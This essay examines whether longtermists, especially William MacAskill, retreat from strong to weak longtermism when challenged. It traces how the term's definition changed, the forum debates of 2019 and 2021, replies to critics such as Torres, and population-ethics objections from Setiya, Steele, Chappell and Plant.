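# Do longtermists retreat from strong to weak longtermism when challenged?

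## The modest claim, the strong claim and the accusation

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is one key moral priority among others. The philosopher William MacAskill proposed the word in 2017 and brought the view to a general audience with his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Most of the longtermists in this dispute belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and use the most effective ways to help others. Their best-known cause is reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

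*The case for strong longtermism* (Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defends a more demanding view, strong longtermism, on which impact on the far future is "the most important feature of our actions today". MacAskill has therefore made a modest claim in a popular book and a much stronger one in an academic paper. Critics accuse longtermists, and him above all, of retreating to the modest claim whenever someone attacks the strong one, a manoeuvre they call motte-and-bailey.

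### What the accusation requires

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel coined the term in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005). A motte-and-bailey castle had a stone tower on a mound (the motte), surrounded by good land (the bailey) with a ditch or similar barrier at its edge. People wanted to live on the land, and the tower was dark and damp. The ditch was enough against a few raiders, but in a serious attack the inhabitants retreated to the tower until the attackers gave up, then returned to the land. In Shackel's analogy, the bailey is a doctrine "desirable to its proponent but only lightly defensible", and the motte is a position that the proponent can easily defend but does not much want.

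One of Shackel's examples is Michel Foucault on truth. Foucault ties truth to power, which sounds like a radical discovery. But he also stipulates that "truth" means a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements, and Shackel argues that this reduces the radical claims to mundane remarks about social institutions. A defender can retreat to the mundane reading when someone refutes the radical one, then return to the radical one when the critic has gone. Redefining a word is therefore one way to create a motte, so the dates when "longtermism" changed its meaning are relevant to the accusation.

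The blogger Scott Alexander helped to popularise the idea, partly through Slate Star Codex's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014), and many people now speak of a motte-and-bailey fallacy. Shackel objected to that usage in a 2014 post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, because a doctrine is a body of propositions and a fallacy is a bad argument. The basic fallacy that such a doctrine makes possible is offering arguments for the motte as if they were arguments for the bailey. A longtermist who showed only that future people matter, and concluded that the far future matters most, would commit this fallacy without retreating from anything. Accusing longtermists of the fallacy therefore requires different evidence from accusing them of retreating.

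The charge of retreat needs three things to be true:

1. The people accused hold the strong claim.
2. When someone challenges the strong claim, those same people defend only the modest one.
3. Afterwards they go on asserting the strong claim, or acting on it.

A person who never held the strong claim is a moderate. Someone who held it, gave it up under criticism and did not return to it has changed her mind, which is a reasonable response to criticism. Someone who answers the objection by arguing for the strong claim itself has not retreated, even if her argument is weak.

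Shackel is less strict about whether one person must make both claims. Some people had defended themselves by pointing out that one person advances the bailey and another the motte. He accepts this as an answer to a charge of fallacy, since a fallacy requires a single argument, but rejects it when both people say they hold the same doctrine. In that case, he writes in Practical Ethics, some believers can press the bold version under cover that others provide. His looser standard would let a critic conclude that longtermists retreat from the strong claim because one spokesman is cautious and one donor is uncompromising. That seems too easy, because the two claims have had different names since 2019 and the spokesman and the donor may openly hold different doctrines. MacAskill's case hardly raises this problem, since he wrote the book and co-wrote the paper.

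Shackel also requires something of the doctrine itself, whereas the three conditions above concern only its advocates' conduct. He calls the diagnosis "invariably fatal" because he thinks a motte-and-bailey doctrine survives only through its adherents' constant movement between the two positions. Strong longtermism does not obviously fit that description. Greaves and MacAskill defend it by name and at length, replying to objections about cluelessness and about tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. Those replies may fail, but a view with its own published defence does not depend on a motte in the way Shackel's examples do. Strong longtermism could also be true even if its advocates were evasive.

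### Three claims, and the words for them

In this dispute, "the modest claim" can mean either that future people matter or that the long-term future is a key moral priority, which is the thesis of MacAskill's book. The strong claim is that the far future is the most important consideration.

The claim that future people matter is the easiest to accept. In the book's opening chapter, MacAskill argues for it with cases such as broken glass on a hiking trail. If a child will cut herself on the glass, he argues, it makes no moral difference whether that happens next week or in a century. He allows that special relationships and reciprocity may give us reason to care more about our contemporaries, and asks only that future people count for a significant amount.

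Getting from "future people matter" to a key priority requires at least two more claims, that there could be a great many future people and that we can make their lives go better. Someone who thinks the effects of our actions are wholly unpredictable beyond a few decades could agree that future people matter and still reject the second claim. In *‘Longtermism’* (2019), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, MacAskill rejects a proposal from Greaves to define the term by the idea that an outcome has the same intrinsic value whenever it occurs. He considers this too broad, because a person could accept it and still see no point in trying to improve the long run. So "future people matter" falls short of longtermism even on the modest definition, and a longtermist who answered every objection with it would be defending less than the book does.

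The strong claim is older than the word "longtermism". The main thesis of Nick Beckstead's 2013 dissertation was that "what matters most" in expectation is doing what is best for humanity's trajectory over millions of years and more. People who shared such concerns had no common label and usually described themselves as interested in reducing existential risk. In October 2017 MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism". His definition, which he reproduces in the 2019 post, made the very long-run effects of what we do today the "most important determinant" of how valuable our actions are. This was the strong claim, although he did not call it "strong".

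By July 2019 MacAskill wanted "longtermism" on its own to mean something weaker, mainly because he expected the public to accept the weaker idea and resist the stronger. His post distinguishes three grades. Longtermism becomes "an ethical view that is particularly concerned with ensuring long-run outcomes go well". Strong longtermism holds that long-run outcomes are "the thing we should be most concerned about", which MacAskill says matches his original definition. Very strong longtermism gives them "overwhelming importance". He also suggests a fuller, three-part definition of the weakest grade: people at future times matter just as much as people now, society currently favours the living over them, and we should act to correct this. Under this definition, longtermism would stop being true once society cared enough about the future, a consequence he welcomes. The definition of strong longtermism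 includes no such condition, although its truth may also depend on how much others are already spending.

The same post contains drafts of two technical theses, which reappear that September in the first working-paper version of Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. MacAskill had noticed a flaw in the 2017 wording. Even if most of the value of our actions lies in their long-run effects, most of the *difference* in value between one action and another might lie in their short-run effects, and then it would make sense to focus on the short run. The new theses therefore compare options. Under the axiological thesis, the best option "in a wide class of decision situations" belongs to a "fairly small subset" of options, those with the best effects on the very long-run future. "Best" means best *ex ante*, judged by the information available when we decide. In practice, one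 draws up a shortlist by looking only at effects more than 100 or even 1,000 years away, then considers nearer effects to choose from the shortlist. Greaves and MacAskill called these nearer effects "little more than tie-breakers", a phrase missing from the later version.

The companion thesis is deontic, which means it concerns what we ought to do, whereas axiological claims concern which options are better. Many moral theories distinguish the two, so it might be better for me to give away most of my income even if I have no duty to. The 2019 deontic thesis has the same form as the axiological one, with "the option one ought to choose" in place of "the best option". Greaves and MacAskill say in their introduction that they accept longtermism "but go further", so the modest and strong views were both in print under separate names from September 2019.

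The version of June 2021 narrows the scope and adds a second test. Greaves and MacAskill now restrict the axiological thesis to "the most important decision situations facing agents today", which they take to be a society or an individual spending money with no restriction on the cause, and an individual choosing a career. In those situations, they hold:

- "Every option that is near-best overall is near-best for the far future."
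- Every such option also "delivers much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future".

The far future begins surprisingly long after the decision, say 100 years. The thesis is comparative, and its authors deny believing that near-term benefits are small in absolute terms. These qualifications narrow the thesis, but its core has not changed since 2017. The authors first summarize the axiological version by calling far-future effects "the most important determinant" of the value of our options, which is almost word for word how MacAskill once defined plain "longtermism".

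In November 2021 MacAskill added a note to the top of his old post with the definition he had settled on for the book. It describes longtermism as the view that making the long-term future go better is "a key moral priority" today. His definition of strong longtermism changes one word, making this "*the* key moral priority". The book uses the first definition, and in an appendix on terminology MacAskill names strong longtermism as a distinct view but adopts only the weaker one.

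Usage still varies, even among his collaborators. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney use "longtermism" on its own for the strong claim. Anyone who cites a longtermist's use of the word as evidence of a retreat needs to check the date and the author first. A sentence from 2018 and one from 2022 can use it for different theses even if the later writer was not responding to criticism.

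### What the claims imply for $100

The 2021 paper gives figures showing how far apart the claims are in practice. Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000, as a rough upper limit on the good that money can do in the near term. A donation of $100 therefore saves 0.025 lives on average. They leave out any effects bednets may have on the distant future. They allow that bednets might even be the best option for the distant future, though they think this is unlikely.

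For the other side of the comparison they need the number of people still to come. Their smallest scenario has humanity staying on Earth for a million years at ten billion lives per century, which makes 10¹⁴ lives. Suppose that we value a risk reduction by its expected value (each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed) and count the loss of a future life like the loss of a present one, a step that depends on population ethics. Then $100 spent on preventing extinction matches the bednets if it lowers the probability of extinction by

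0.025 ÷ 10¹⁴ = 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶,

or one chance in four quadrillion. With their preferred estimate of 10²⁴ future lives the break-even point is ten billion times lower still.

Whether real projects clear that bar is an empirical question, and the paper gives estimates for four of them. The table shows the expected lives saved, or the equivalent in value, per $100. A project clears the bar if its figure is above 0.025.

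| Use of $100 | If 10²⁴ future lives | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceguard, NASA's asteroid survey (to 2012) | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Stronger health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the two larger population estimates, every project beats bednets. On the smallest, Spaceguard beats them by a factor of two, but that money has already been spent, and the further asteroid search and the pandemic work both fall short. That leaves only AI, which beats bednets by a factor of 4,000 based on two judgements: that the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe this century is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. Greaves and MacAskill say plainly that no hard quantitative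 evidence exists for the cost-effectiveness of this work. A reader who rejects the larger population estimates is being asked to trust those two numbers, though AI would still come out ahead if they were too high by a combined factor of a thousand.

Suppose a donor accepts the figures and is choosing between bednets and AI safety. If she believes only that future people matter, she can't give their lives zero weight, but she can give them less weight than the living, or distrust the probabilities, and buy the nets. If she believes that the long-term future is a key moral priority, she should want society to do more to protect it. She can still give this $100 wherever she chooses, just as someone who considers climate change a key priority can consistently give to a hospital.

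Strong longtermism restricts her choice more. On its axiological version, the bednets are not near the best use of the money, because an alternative does 4,000 times as much expected good, nearly all of it in the far future. A project that only just reached the break-even point would not be enough, since the thesis requires much larger benefits. The deontic version adds that she ought to choose an option that is near-best for the far future, and on these figures the nets are not one.

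Suppose an adviser tells the donor to skip the nets because of the factor of 4,000. When a critic objects that children will die of malaria, the adviser answers that surely future people matter too. The following week he gives another donor the same advice for the same reason. This adviser meets all three conditions. If he had answered the critic by defending the 10¹⁴ lives and the two judgements about AI, he would not have retreated, even if he had lost the argument.

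## The change of definition and what longtermists say when challenged

MacAskill publicly explained why he wanted "longtermism", without a qualifier, to name the weaker view, and his critics take much of their evidence from that explanation. In his 2019 post *‘Longtermism’*, he says that the weaker view would appeal to policymakers and business leaders, among others, and that the strong view is unintuitive even to its proponents. He adds that "we'd achieve most of what we want to achieve" if the public came to treat the long-run future as one important priority and acted on that. He also observes that successful movements such as environmentalism and feminism call their cause important, but not the most important thing. The only philosophies he could think of that make the larger claim were totalitarian Marxism and fascism, though a commenter suggested utilitarianism and Christianity.

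These reasons concern how people will receive the word, and none of them bears on which view is true. MacAskill was deciding what a word should mean, and it is reasonable to consider how people will hear it. But a critic can fairly question the phrase "what we want to achieve", which suggests a group that has a larger aim and expects to achieve most of it by persuading people of a smaller claim.

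Another passage looks worse for MacAskill. He preferred a short explicit definition to leaving the word undefined, and one of his arguments was that longtermists need not mention the definition often. It might be "just something we can refer to if people are grossly misrepresenting the position", and if it proved unhelpful, "we can quietly drop it". A definition that advocates produce mainly when critics attack resembles Shackel's tower, which people use in an emergency and otherwise avoid. MacAskill may have meant only that a definition helps to correct critics who really do misrepresent longtermism. But the same definition would work just as well against a critic who had described the strong view accurately.

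On 19 August 2019, within a month of the post, a reader called ishaan warned of a "motte-bailey style of argument", in which someone doubts that far-future projects do more good than others and is told in reply that future people matter equally. The warning was about how people might come to use the word "longtermism", and ishaan did not accuse anyone of arguing this way. ishaan thought MacAskill's definition reduced the risk, because it committed longtermists to acting on the future's behalf as well as valuing it.

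Several commenters asked MacAskill to weaken his clause that future people matter "just as much" as people now to say only that they matter. Though the weaker claim would have been easier to defend, he refused, because economists who discount the future at a typical 1.5% a year would then count as longtermists. At that rate, a person living 1,000 years from now counts for about a three-millionth as much as a person today. Yet he wrote that the best reason to change his mind would be evidence that a weaker version would "capture a lot more people". He cited a survey he had run with Aron Vallinder as a sign that his wording already had broad appeal. David Moss, another commenter, replied that such survey questions inflate agreement, since few people like to say that anyone matters less. MacAskill agreed, but thought endorsement was still the right test for a definition. The book's weaker wording,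 that future people matter "significantly", is close to one that Owen Cotton-Barratt had suggested in the same discussion.

Public appeal influenced the definition, and MacAskill said so under his own name in a 2019 forum post that anyone could read. This is good evidence that he was not running a secret campaign, but weaker evidence that his later readers knew about the influence, since few people who bought the book in 2022 would have read the post.

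The discussion also gives a clue to what he believed. He told the commenters that "strong or very strong longtermism seems correct" if one adds some assumptions to the minimal definition: that everyone should promote the same impartial good, that we should maximize expected value, and that the future is big and we can affect it. He did not say whether he accepted all of these assumptions. In another reply under *‘Longtermism’*, evidently also his, he called the strong version much less intuitive and asked, "do we want to push that?"

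### The deleted passage

The remark about tie-breakers that Greaves and MacAskill dropped from their paper was part of a blunter passage. They wrote in the 2019 draft that we can "in the first instance often simply ignore" everything that happens in the first 100 or even 1,000 years. Vaden Masrani's *Against longtermism* (2020) quotes the passage in full. In *The Long, Long, Long Run*, a review of MacAskill's book in the journal Democracy, Rob Reich and Lorenzo Manuali write that Greaves and MacAskill's reasons for removing it were not philosophical. MacAskill told a reporter that they feared it was "misleading" for readers.

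His explanation is plausible, because Masrani seems to have been misled. Masrani summarizes strong longtermism as the view that we should simply ignore the effects of our actions over the next 100 to 1,000 years. He leaves out the qualifiers "in the first instance" and "often", and so misses the second step, in which we use near-term effects to choose between the options on the shortlist.

But the deletion changed little. In the later version, Greaves and MacAskill still hold that every near-best option is near-best for the far future, and Reich and Manuali rely on that claim to argue that strong longtermism leaves less room for buying bednets. MacAskill also did not remove the same two-step procedure from his 2019 post. He and Greaves made the strong claim sound milder but kept arguing for it, rather than retreating to weak longtermism.

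### What the popular book leaves out

In September 2022, soon after MacAskill's book came out, Salon published *Selling “longtermism”*, in which Émile P. Torres, a scholar who had already published several attacks on longtermism, accused its advocates of marketing it. Torres points out that effective altruists chose their movement's name by vote, with its appeal in mind, and that they discuss their "brand" at length on their forum. Torres thinks MacAskill picked the weaker definition of longtermism for the same kind of reason, and that the book is a version of the doctrine "designed for mass consumption".

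Torres also reports that MacAskill is most "sympathetic" with the strong definition and believes it is "probably right". This would be the most important evidence in the article, because MacAskill can retreat from the strong claim only if he holds it. But Torres quotes these words while discussing the 2019 post, which does not contain them. MacAskill may have written them elsewhere.

Torres's main example of an omission is digital people, conscious minds that would run on computers. In their 2021 paper, Greaves and MacAskill estimate that the Milky Way could hold 10⁴⁵ of them. According to Torres, MacAskill's book mentions digital minds only as a possible source of extra researchers to sustain technological progress. When a Reddit user asked MacAskill whether the book covered the wellbeing of digital minds, he answered that he had "really wanted to discuss this", thought the topic really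 important, and "ended up just not having space". Torres guesses that the real reason was MacAskill's fear that readers would find the idea too weird.

Torres offers no direct evidence for that guess, but it has some basis. MacAskill has said that the publishers of his earlier book, *Doing Good Better*, did not want it to be too weird and disliked his material on animals. *WWOTF*, a post about *What We Owe the Future*, reports his team's answer when asked whether the same had happened with that book. A colleague of MacAskill's replied that he knew of nothing that had been cut because of the publisher, at least since he joined in mid-2021. He said MacAskill had himself chosen to fit the content to a general audience, as writers ordinarily do.

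The omission hardly matters to the book's thesis, since one can think the long-term future is a key priority because of ordinary human descendants alone. It matters more to a reader who wants to know where the author's reasoning leads. Two of the paper's four projects beat bednets only if one uses its larger population estimates. Someone who had read only the book would not know how much the case for strong longtermism can depend on enormous numbers of people, some of them digital.

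Reich and Manuali make the more careful version of the accusation. Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, served on the board of the charity evaluator GiveWell for six years, and he and Manuali praise effective altruism's early work on poverty. They argue that MacAskill must choose between strong longtermism, which is radical and which few people would embrace, and a watered-down version whose conclusions are common sense and need no new philosophy. He embraces only the weaker view in the book, and they conclude that he did so out of concern for branding. They write that the strong view is "hidden from view—though not disavowed". They also say that this kind of writing can lead to an attempt to deceive the reader.

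"Not disavowed" is accurate, but "hidden" is harder to accept, because Reich and Manuali quote the appendix in which MacAskill defines strong longtermism and says that the book departs from it. An appendix is an obscure place to say this, and they are right that he owed readers a fuller account of how the two views relate. But he had already defended the strong view in a paper with "strong longtermism" in its title, so a reader who finds the term in the appendix can look it up. A motte-and-bailey doctrine normally depends on people failing to notice that there are two claims. MacAskill gave the claims different names, which makes them much easier to tell apart, though some readers will still miss the difference.

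Their dilemma also leaves out a third possibility, that he is confident of the weaker view and unsure about the strong one. The weaker view is also less widely held than they suggest. Reich and Manuali write that no one assigns zero value to future generations, but in the 2019 discussion a commenter called Larks reported meeting many people who did, some of them at effective altruism events. Even if those people were unusual, the claim that future people count is much weaker than the claim that they are a key priority.

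I see nothing wrong in general with leaning towards a strong claim and arguing in public for a weaker one. Someone who wants to end all livestock farming can honestly campaign for larger cages, because she believes larger cages are better. She becomes dishonest if a farmer asks what her ultimate goal is and she answers that she only wants larger cages. So whether longtermists have been honest depends largely on what they said when someone asked them directly.

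### The denials of August 2021

David Manheim raised the question a year before the book came out, in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Towards a Weaker Longtermism* (2021). He proposed giving the near term and the long term roughly equal weight, and contrasted this with a "strong longtermism" camp that seemed to want effective altruism to focus entirely on the long term. He named MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), as typical of that camp.

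Ord replied on 11 August, "I don't think I'm a proponent of strong longtermism at all", going by the definition in the earlier draft of Greaves and MacAskill's paper. He was happy to call himself a longtermist in the way that people call themselves environmentalists, with the environment as a core concern but not the only thing that matters. He also quoted a passage from his own book that goes a little further, suggesting that our generation's "most important role may be" how we shape humanity's story, though the "may" makes this weaker than the strong claim. Ord did not co-write the paper, and unless his denial was insincere, he is a moderate and the charge of retreat does not apply to him.

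MacAskill's answer, ten days later, is harder to interpret. He wrote, "I'm also not defending or promoting strong longtermism in my next book", and agreed with Ord's comparison to environmentalism. Manheim thanked him, said he was glad to learn MacAskill's "actual position", and corrected the post. But MacAskill had described the thesis of a book, and had not said that the strong view was false or that he did not hold it.

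In a second comment the same day, MacAskill agreed with a complaint from Carl Shulman, who works on existential risk, that when people write about the implications of a worldview, readers assume they give it 100% weight. MacAskill said this was true of him and the strong longtermism paper, and even truer of Greaves, who "really doesn't know whether she buys strong longtermism". He said her view depended heavily on how much a given amount of money could reduce the risk of extinction. He explained that philosophers write articles to make a forceful case rather than to state exactly what they believe, and that he and Greaves had not expected so many people to read theirs. He had suggested to her that they change phrases like "defend strong longtermism" to "explore the case for strong longtermism".

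This fits badly with the introduction to the 2019 draft, where Greaves and MacAskill say that they accept longtermism "but go further". Readers could reasonably take that as a statement of belief. The two may have overstated their confidence in the draft, or lost some of it later. Either way, MacAskill softened his stance after people objected. But he proposed putting the softer wording in the paper itself, which would make it harder to return to the bolder claim afterwards. The comments are from 2021, and he, Greaves and Ord may all have changed their minds since.

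Other commenters gave Manheim more mixed replies. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours with MacAskill, wrote that nobody was proposing to go "100% on strong longtermism" and that no one called longtermist causes astronomically more impactful. Ryan Carey objected that "a fair minority of longtermists certainly say and believe this". Todd then cited a survey in which leaders in the movement compared the value of money in funds for different causes. Most would not call one fund even 100 times better than another.

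That survey is weaker evidence of moderation than it looks, because people who give moderate ratios may still think long-term work is far more effective. Habryka, who had taken it one year, explained that he avoided extreme ratios because near-term charities such as GiveWell also help longtermist work to happen. He thought work on the long-term future was astronomically more effective when the two were compared as causes. He also said his main reason for not wanting effective altruism to drop nearly everything else was that this would break implicit promises the movement had made to the outside world.

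There was also some confusion about how large a difference counts as strong longtermism. Darius Meissner thought it implausible that longtermist projects were astronomically better, by which he meant a factor of something like 10³⁰. A commenter called Alex HT thought a factor of 1,000 plausible if one ignored the ways near-term charities help the movement itself. Meissner replied that 1,000 was nowhere near astronomical. But strong longtermism requires only that the best options do much more good in the far future than in the near future. A factor of 1,000 would surely satisfy that, so someone can truthfully deny the astronomical claim and still be a strong longtermist.

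John Halstead came closest to asking for a motte. He wanted a name for a less contentious form of longtermism, on which the long term "deserves a seat at the top table", and saw value in a version "that we would be willing to stand behind in public". He said elsewhere in the discussion that moral uncertainty gave him little reason to hedge between near-term and long-term causes. A critic could reasonably suspect that he wanted one doctrine for the public and another for himself. But he may only have wanted a version that longtermists could honestly agree on, and he did not propose to keep asserting the strong claim while defending the weaker one.

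When Manheim challenged the strong view, Habryka and Alex HT argued for it, though Alex HT added that his overall view was somewhat more moderate. This is the opposite of the behaviour the critics describe. Todd and Shulman answered with more moderate views, and Ord denied holding the strong one. The defence that longtermists differ among themselves is therefore true, and in this case they disagreed on a single page. That defence does not excuse an individual who changes position, but a quotation from Habryka cannot show that Ord changed his.

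### The replies to Torres

The standard longtermist reply to Torres was that the criticism applied to an older or narrower doctrine. *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* (Haydn Belfield, 2021) grants that many criticisms of the philosopher Nick Bostrom "strike true". Bostrom founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and wrote much of the early work on existential risk. Belfield argues that Ord, Greaves and MacAskill have since restated longtermism so that it needs neither total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize the sum of everyone's wellbeing, nor trillions of simulated minds. *Remarks about longtermism* (2022) similarly argues that Torres conflates longtermism with a brand of technological utopianism, though some early proponents had over-emphasized it.

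A critic may see this as the retreat in question, since each objection turns out to apply to a version of longtermism that the person answering doesn't hold. Belfield's answer to Torres can be checked against a comment he left on MacAskill's post in July 2019, two years earlier. In it he called himself "pretty longtermist", said he was unsure whether future people matter just as much as people now, and asked for a weaker definition. He defended roughly the same view in 2021, so he had no stronger position to retreat from.

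Avital Balwit, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, answered two further essays by Torres in 2021. She opened with the weak definition and complained that Torres had never clearly defined the view. She also accused Torres of cutting qualifications out of quotations. For example, Bostrom had written that reducing existential risk should be priorities one to four "for standard utilitarians", and Torres had left out those three words.

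Torres replied that the definition was very misleading and blamed longtermism's leading advocates for this. Torres said the essays were aimed at the longtermism in Bostrom's work and in recent publications by Ord, Greaves and MacAskill, and criticized the case those authors make, whether or not they personally believe it. Torres even claimed to be a longtermist in the sense of caring about the long term. The reply is fair in the case of Greaves and MacAskill, because defining longtermism as something weaker doesn't answer a criticism of the argument in a paper on strong longtermism.

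Balwit went beyond the definition, however, and argued that extinction would be terrible because billions of people would never get to live, and that limited resources make it right to encourage people to work on existential risks rather than smaller ones. The first claim is among the most disputed premises behind the strong view, and she defended it openly. Torres objected to a subtler shift, from saying that future people matter if they exist to saying that we should make sure they exist. Many readers will accept the first statement but resist the second. But since Balwit argued for both, her reply is a poor example of a longtermist retreating to the claim that nobody disputes.

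The best candidate for a real retreat is a remark MacAskill made in 2022. Torres reports in Salon that MacAskill, in an NPR interview that mentioned Torres's criticisms, spoke of critics "attacking a straw man". Torres quotes only that phrase, so it is unclear which criticism MacAskill meant. He was right to object if someone had said that his book tells readers to put the far future above everything else. But if the criticism was that longtermists have argued for doing so, it was accurate, because he had co-written the best-known argument for it. Even then, whether he was retreating depends on how far he believed that argument in 2022. The year before, he had said only that he was not certain of it.

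## Kieran Setiya's objection and the premises that lead to the strong claim

MacAskill's book opens with an argument from three premises: future people count, there could be a lot of them, and we can make their lives go better. MacAskill calls these premises simple and not particularly controversial, and says that taking them seriously "amounts to a moral revolution". In *The New Moral Mathematics* (Boston Review, August 2022), the philosopher Kieran Setiya agrees that they are simple and thinks most people who worry about climate change would accept them. But he objects that the revolution depends on "contentious, counterintuitive claims" in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist.

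Setiya supposes that humanity lasts another million years, like a typical mammalian species, at a tenth of its present population. That makes 8 trillion future people, less than a tenth of Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate. Suppose we can either save a million people today or lower the probability of premature extinction by 0.0001%, which is one in a million. The reduction in risk is worth

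8,000,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000,000 lives

in expectation, eight times as many as we could save today. Utilitarianism therefore tells us to let the million die. Setiya does not attribute this verdict to MacAskill, and he notes that effective altruists need not be utilitarians about morality as a whole. But he thinks similar arithmetic governs their charity and leads them to longtermism.

Nearly all of those eight million people will never exist if humanity dies out. If their absence is no loss, only the 8 billion people now alive count, and a one-in-a-million chance of saving them is worth 8,000 lives. Saving the million today is then 125 times better. The answer therefore depends on the premise that it is a loss if people never come to exist, which a reader could easily miss in the words "future people count".

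Setiya says that the advertised premises are too weak to support the conclusion MacAskill draws in the book, that we should try to ensure that "future civilization will be big". This differs from the charge of retreat, which concerns a weakened conclusion. We can check Setiya's objection by reading the book, without knowing what MacAskill said to his critics or when. MacAskill could answer it without changing his conclusion, by stating the missing premise at the start and defending it. He doesn't defend it until chapter 8.

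### Neutrality about creating people

In that chapter MacAskill argues against the intuition of neutrality, the view that adding a happy person to the world does not in itself make the world better. He favours something close to the total view, which judges an outcome by the sum of the wellbeing in it. Setiya defends neutrality. In a passage that City Journal quotes, he says that we should welcome a person's existence once she is born, but that this doesn't mean we should have seen it as an improvement beforehand. The magazine's reviewer asks how adding something good, and nothing bad, could fail to be an improvement. A neutralist can answer that a good life is good for the person who has it, and that nobody misses out if that person never exists.

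Ordinary policy is mostly consistent with Setiya's view. When governments decide how much to spend on preventing road deaths, they usually ignore the children the victims might have had. The Economist quotes the philosopher John Broome's remark that potential offspring have "never been counted as part of the value of saving your life".

Setiya also discusses Derek Parfit's comparison, recounted in The New York Review of Books, of world peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit guessed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between that war and extinction was very much greater. On Setiya's figures, going from peace to the 99% war kills 7.92 billion people. Going from that war to extinction kills the other 80 million and also prevents 8 trillion lives, so on the total view the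 second step is about a thousand times worse than the first. If we count only deaths, the first step is 99 times worse than the second. Setiya concludes that if neutrality is right, "the longtermist's mathematics rest on a mistake" and the truth is much closer to common sense. He allows that we may still be doing far too little about pandemics and nuclear war.

The philosopher Katie Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, quotes these passages and replies that neutrality has strange implications of its own. Suppose two people have wellbeing of 2 and 3, and we could add a third person at either 4 or 5. If adding her at either level left the world exactly as good as before, the two resulting worlds would be equally good, but the one where she has 5 is clearly better. Neutralists therefore say that the worlds with and without her are incommensurable, meaning that neither is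 better and they are not equally good. Setiya similarly says that being a philosopher is on a par with being a poet, but it doesn't follow that being a philosopher is equally good regardless of the pay.

Incommensurability then spreads to other comparisons, as Steele shows with a case from Wlodek Rabinowicz. In the original world, two people have welfare levels of 3 and 4. A second world adds a third person at 1, and by neutrality it is no worse. In the final world all three people are at 3, which is an improvement on the second because the total rises from 8 to 9 and everyone is equal. The final world therefore can't be worse than the original, even though one person has dropped from 4 to 3 and the only thing to set against her loss is the existence of a new person.

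Adding people can cancel gains in the same way. Peace is far better than extinction for everyone now alive, but it also brings many new people into existence. Steele argues that neutrality therefore plausibly makes peace and extinction incommensurable. Setiya, like nearly everyone, thinks peace is better.

Steele's argument is a serious problem for neutrality as a complete account of which outcomes are better, but it doesn't establish the strong claim. Greaves and MacAskill need the benefits in the far future to be much larger than those in the near term, and "incommensurable" doesn't mean "much larger". Steele also allows that some version of neutrality may be defensible.

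In *Puzzles for everyone*, Richard Yetter Chappell accuses Setiya of offering a false choice between total utilitarianism and neutrality. Setiya rejects the total view because it implies what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion: for any population of people with good lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Chappell thinks neutrality is worse, because it implies that a future utopia is no better than a lifeless rock, and that a good enough party for the living could make up for there being no later generations. He suggests that anyone tempted by the party imagine Cleopatra making the choice. A commenter objected that this example is misleading, because we already exist and can hardly help picturing our own non-existence as a deprivation. Chappell hopes for a view that avoids the repugnant conclusion but still holds that adding sufficiently good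 lives makes the world better.

A view of that kind could be enough to restore the result of Setiya's calculation. If preventing a future life counts for an eighth as much as a death today, saving the million and reducing the risk come out about equal, and any higher weight favours reducing the risk. Doubting the total view is therefore not enough to avoid that result, and Setiya needs either neutrality or a view that gives extra lives very little weight.

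### What the book's three premises prove

In *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, a review for the journal Utilitas, Michael Plant (2023) argues that the three premises don't establish even the modest conclusion. He draws a parallel with philosophers. They matter, there could be many of them, and we can make their lives go better, but nobody would infer "philosopherism", the view that improving philosophers' lives is a key moral priority. The same reasoning would make improving the lives of almost any group a key moral priority.

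A longtermist can reply that future people may vastly outnumber philosophers. That is a good reply, but the argument then rests on a comparison, which also depends on how much we can do for each group and at what cost. Plant complains that MacAskill neither defines "key priority" nor compares the long-term future with rival priorities such as global poverty.

Plant also argues that the premise "future people count" obscures the question of whether hypothetical people count. If a particular person is going to exist, he thinks we should intuitively count her like anyone alive today. But almost all far-future people are hypothetical, because whether they exist depends on what we do, and he doubts that we can benefit or harm someone who may never exist. The more accurate premise would be "hypothetical people count", which he suspects readers would have questioned. MacAskill's example of broken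 glass on a trail makes this issue easy to overlook, since readers picture a child who will be there to step on it.

Crooked Timber's *Utilitarianism* (2026) makes the same distinction in historical terms, arguing that the classical utilitarians counted the living and the children who would actually be born, but not hypothetical extra people. It then describes longtermism as the goal of producing as many descendants as possible, provided that total utility rises. This description is closer to the total view than to MacAskill's definition.

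MacAskill writes on page 9 that his premises are not particularly controversial, but he acknowledges on page 186 that "there is still deep disagreement within philosophy" about population ethics. Plant counts about four pages defending the total view and finds it objectionable to call the premises uncontroversial in a book for non-philosophers. Plant and Setiya are right to criticise how the book presents its premises. But MacAskill also says in chapter 8 that someone who accepts neutrality could still care about making the future good, and might think this much more important than making it long. Neutrality therefore removes one reason to prevent extinction but does not undermine other longtermist aims.

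Plant's doubt about "we can make their lives go better" is less persuasive. Our policies change who is born, so a policy may result in Bob existing instead of Angela, which makes neither of them better off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Defenders of longtermism reply with cases such as a government that buries millions of landmines set to explode in 200 years. If the policy also changes who is born, Plant's reasoning seems to imply that it makes nobody's life go worse. More plausibly, the policy makes the future worse without being worse for any particular person. MacAskill could answer the objection by saying that we can make *the future* go better.

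### The premises that the strong claim adds
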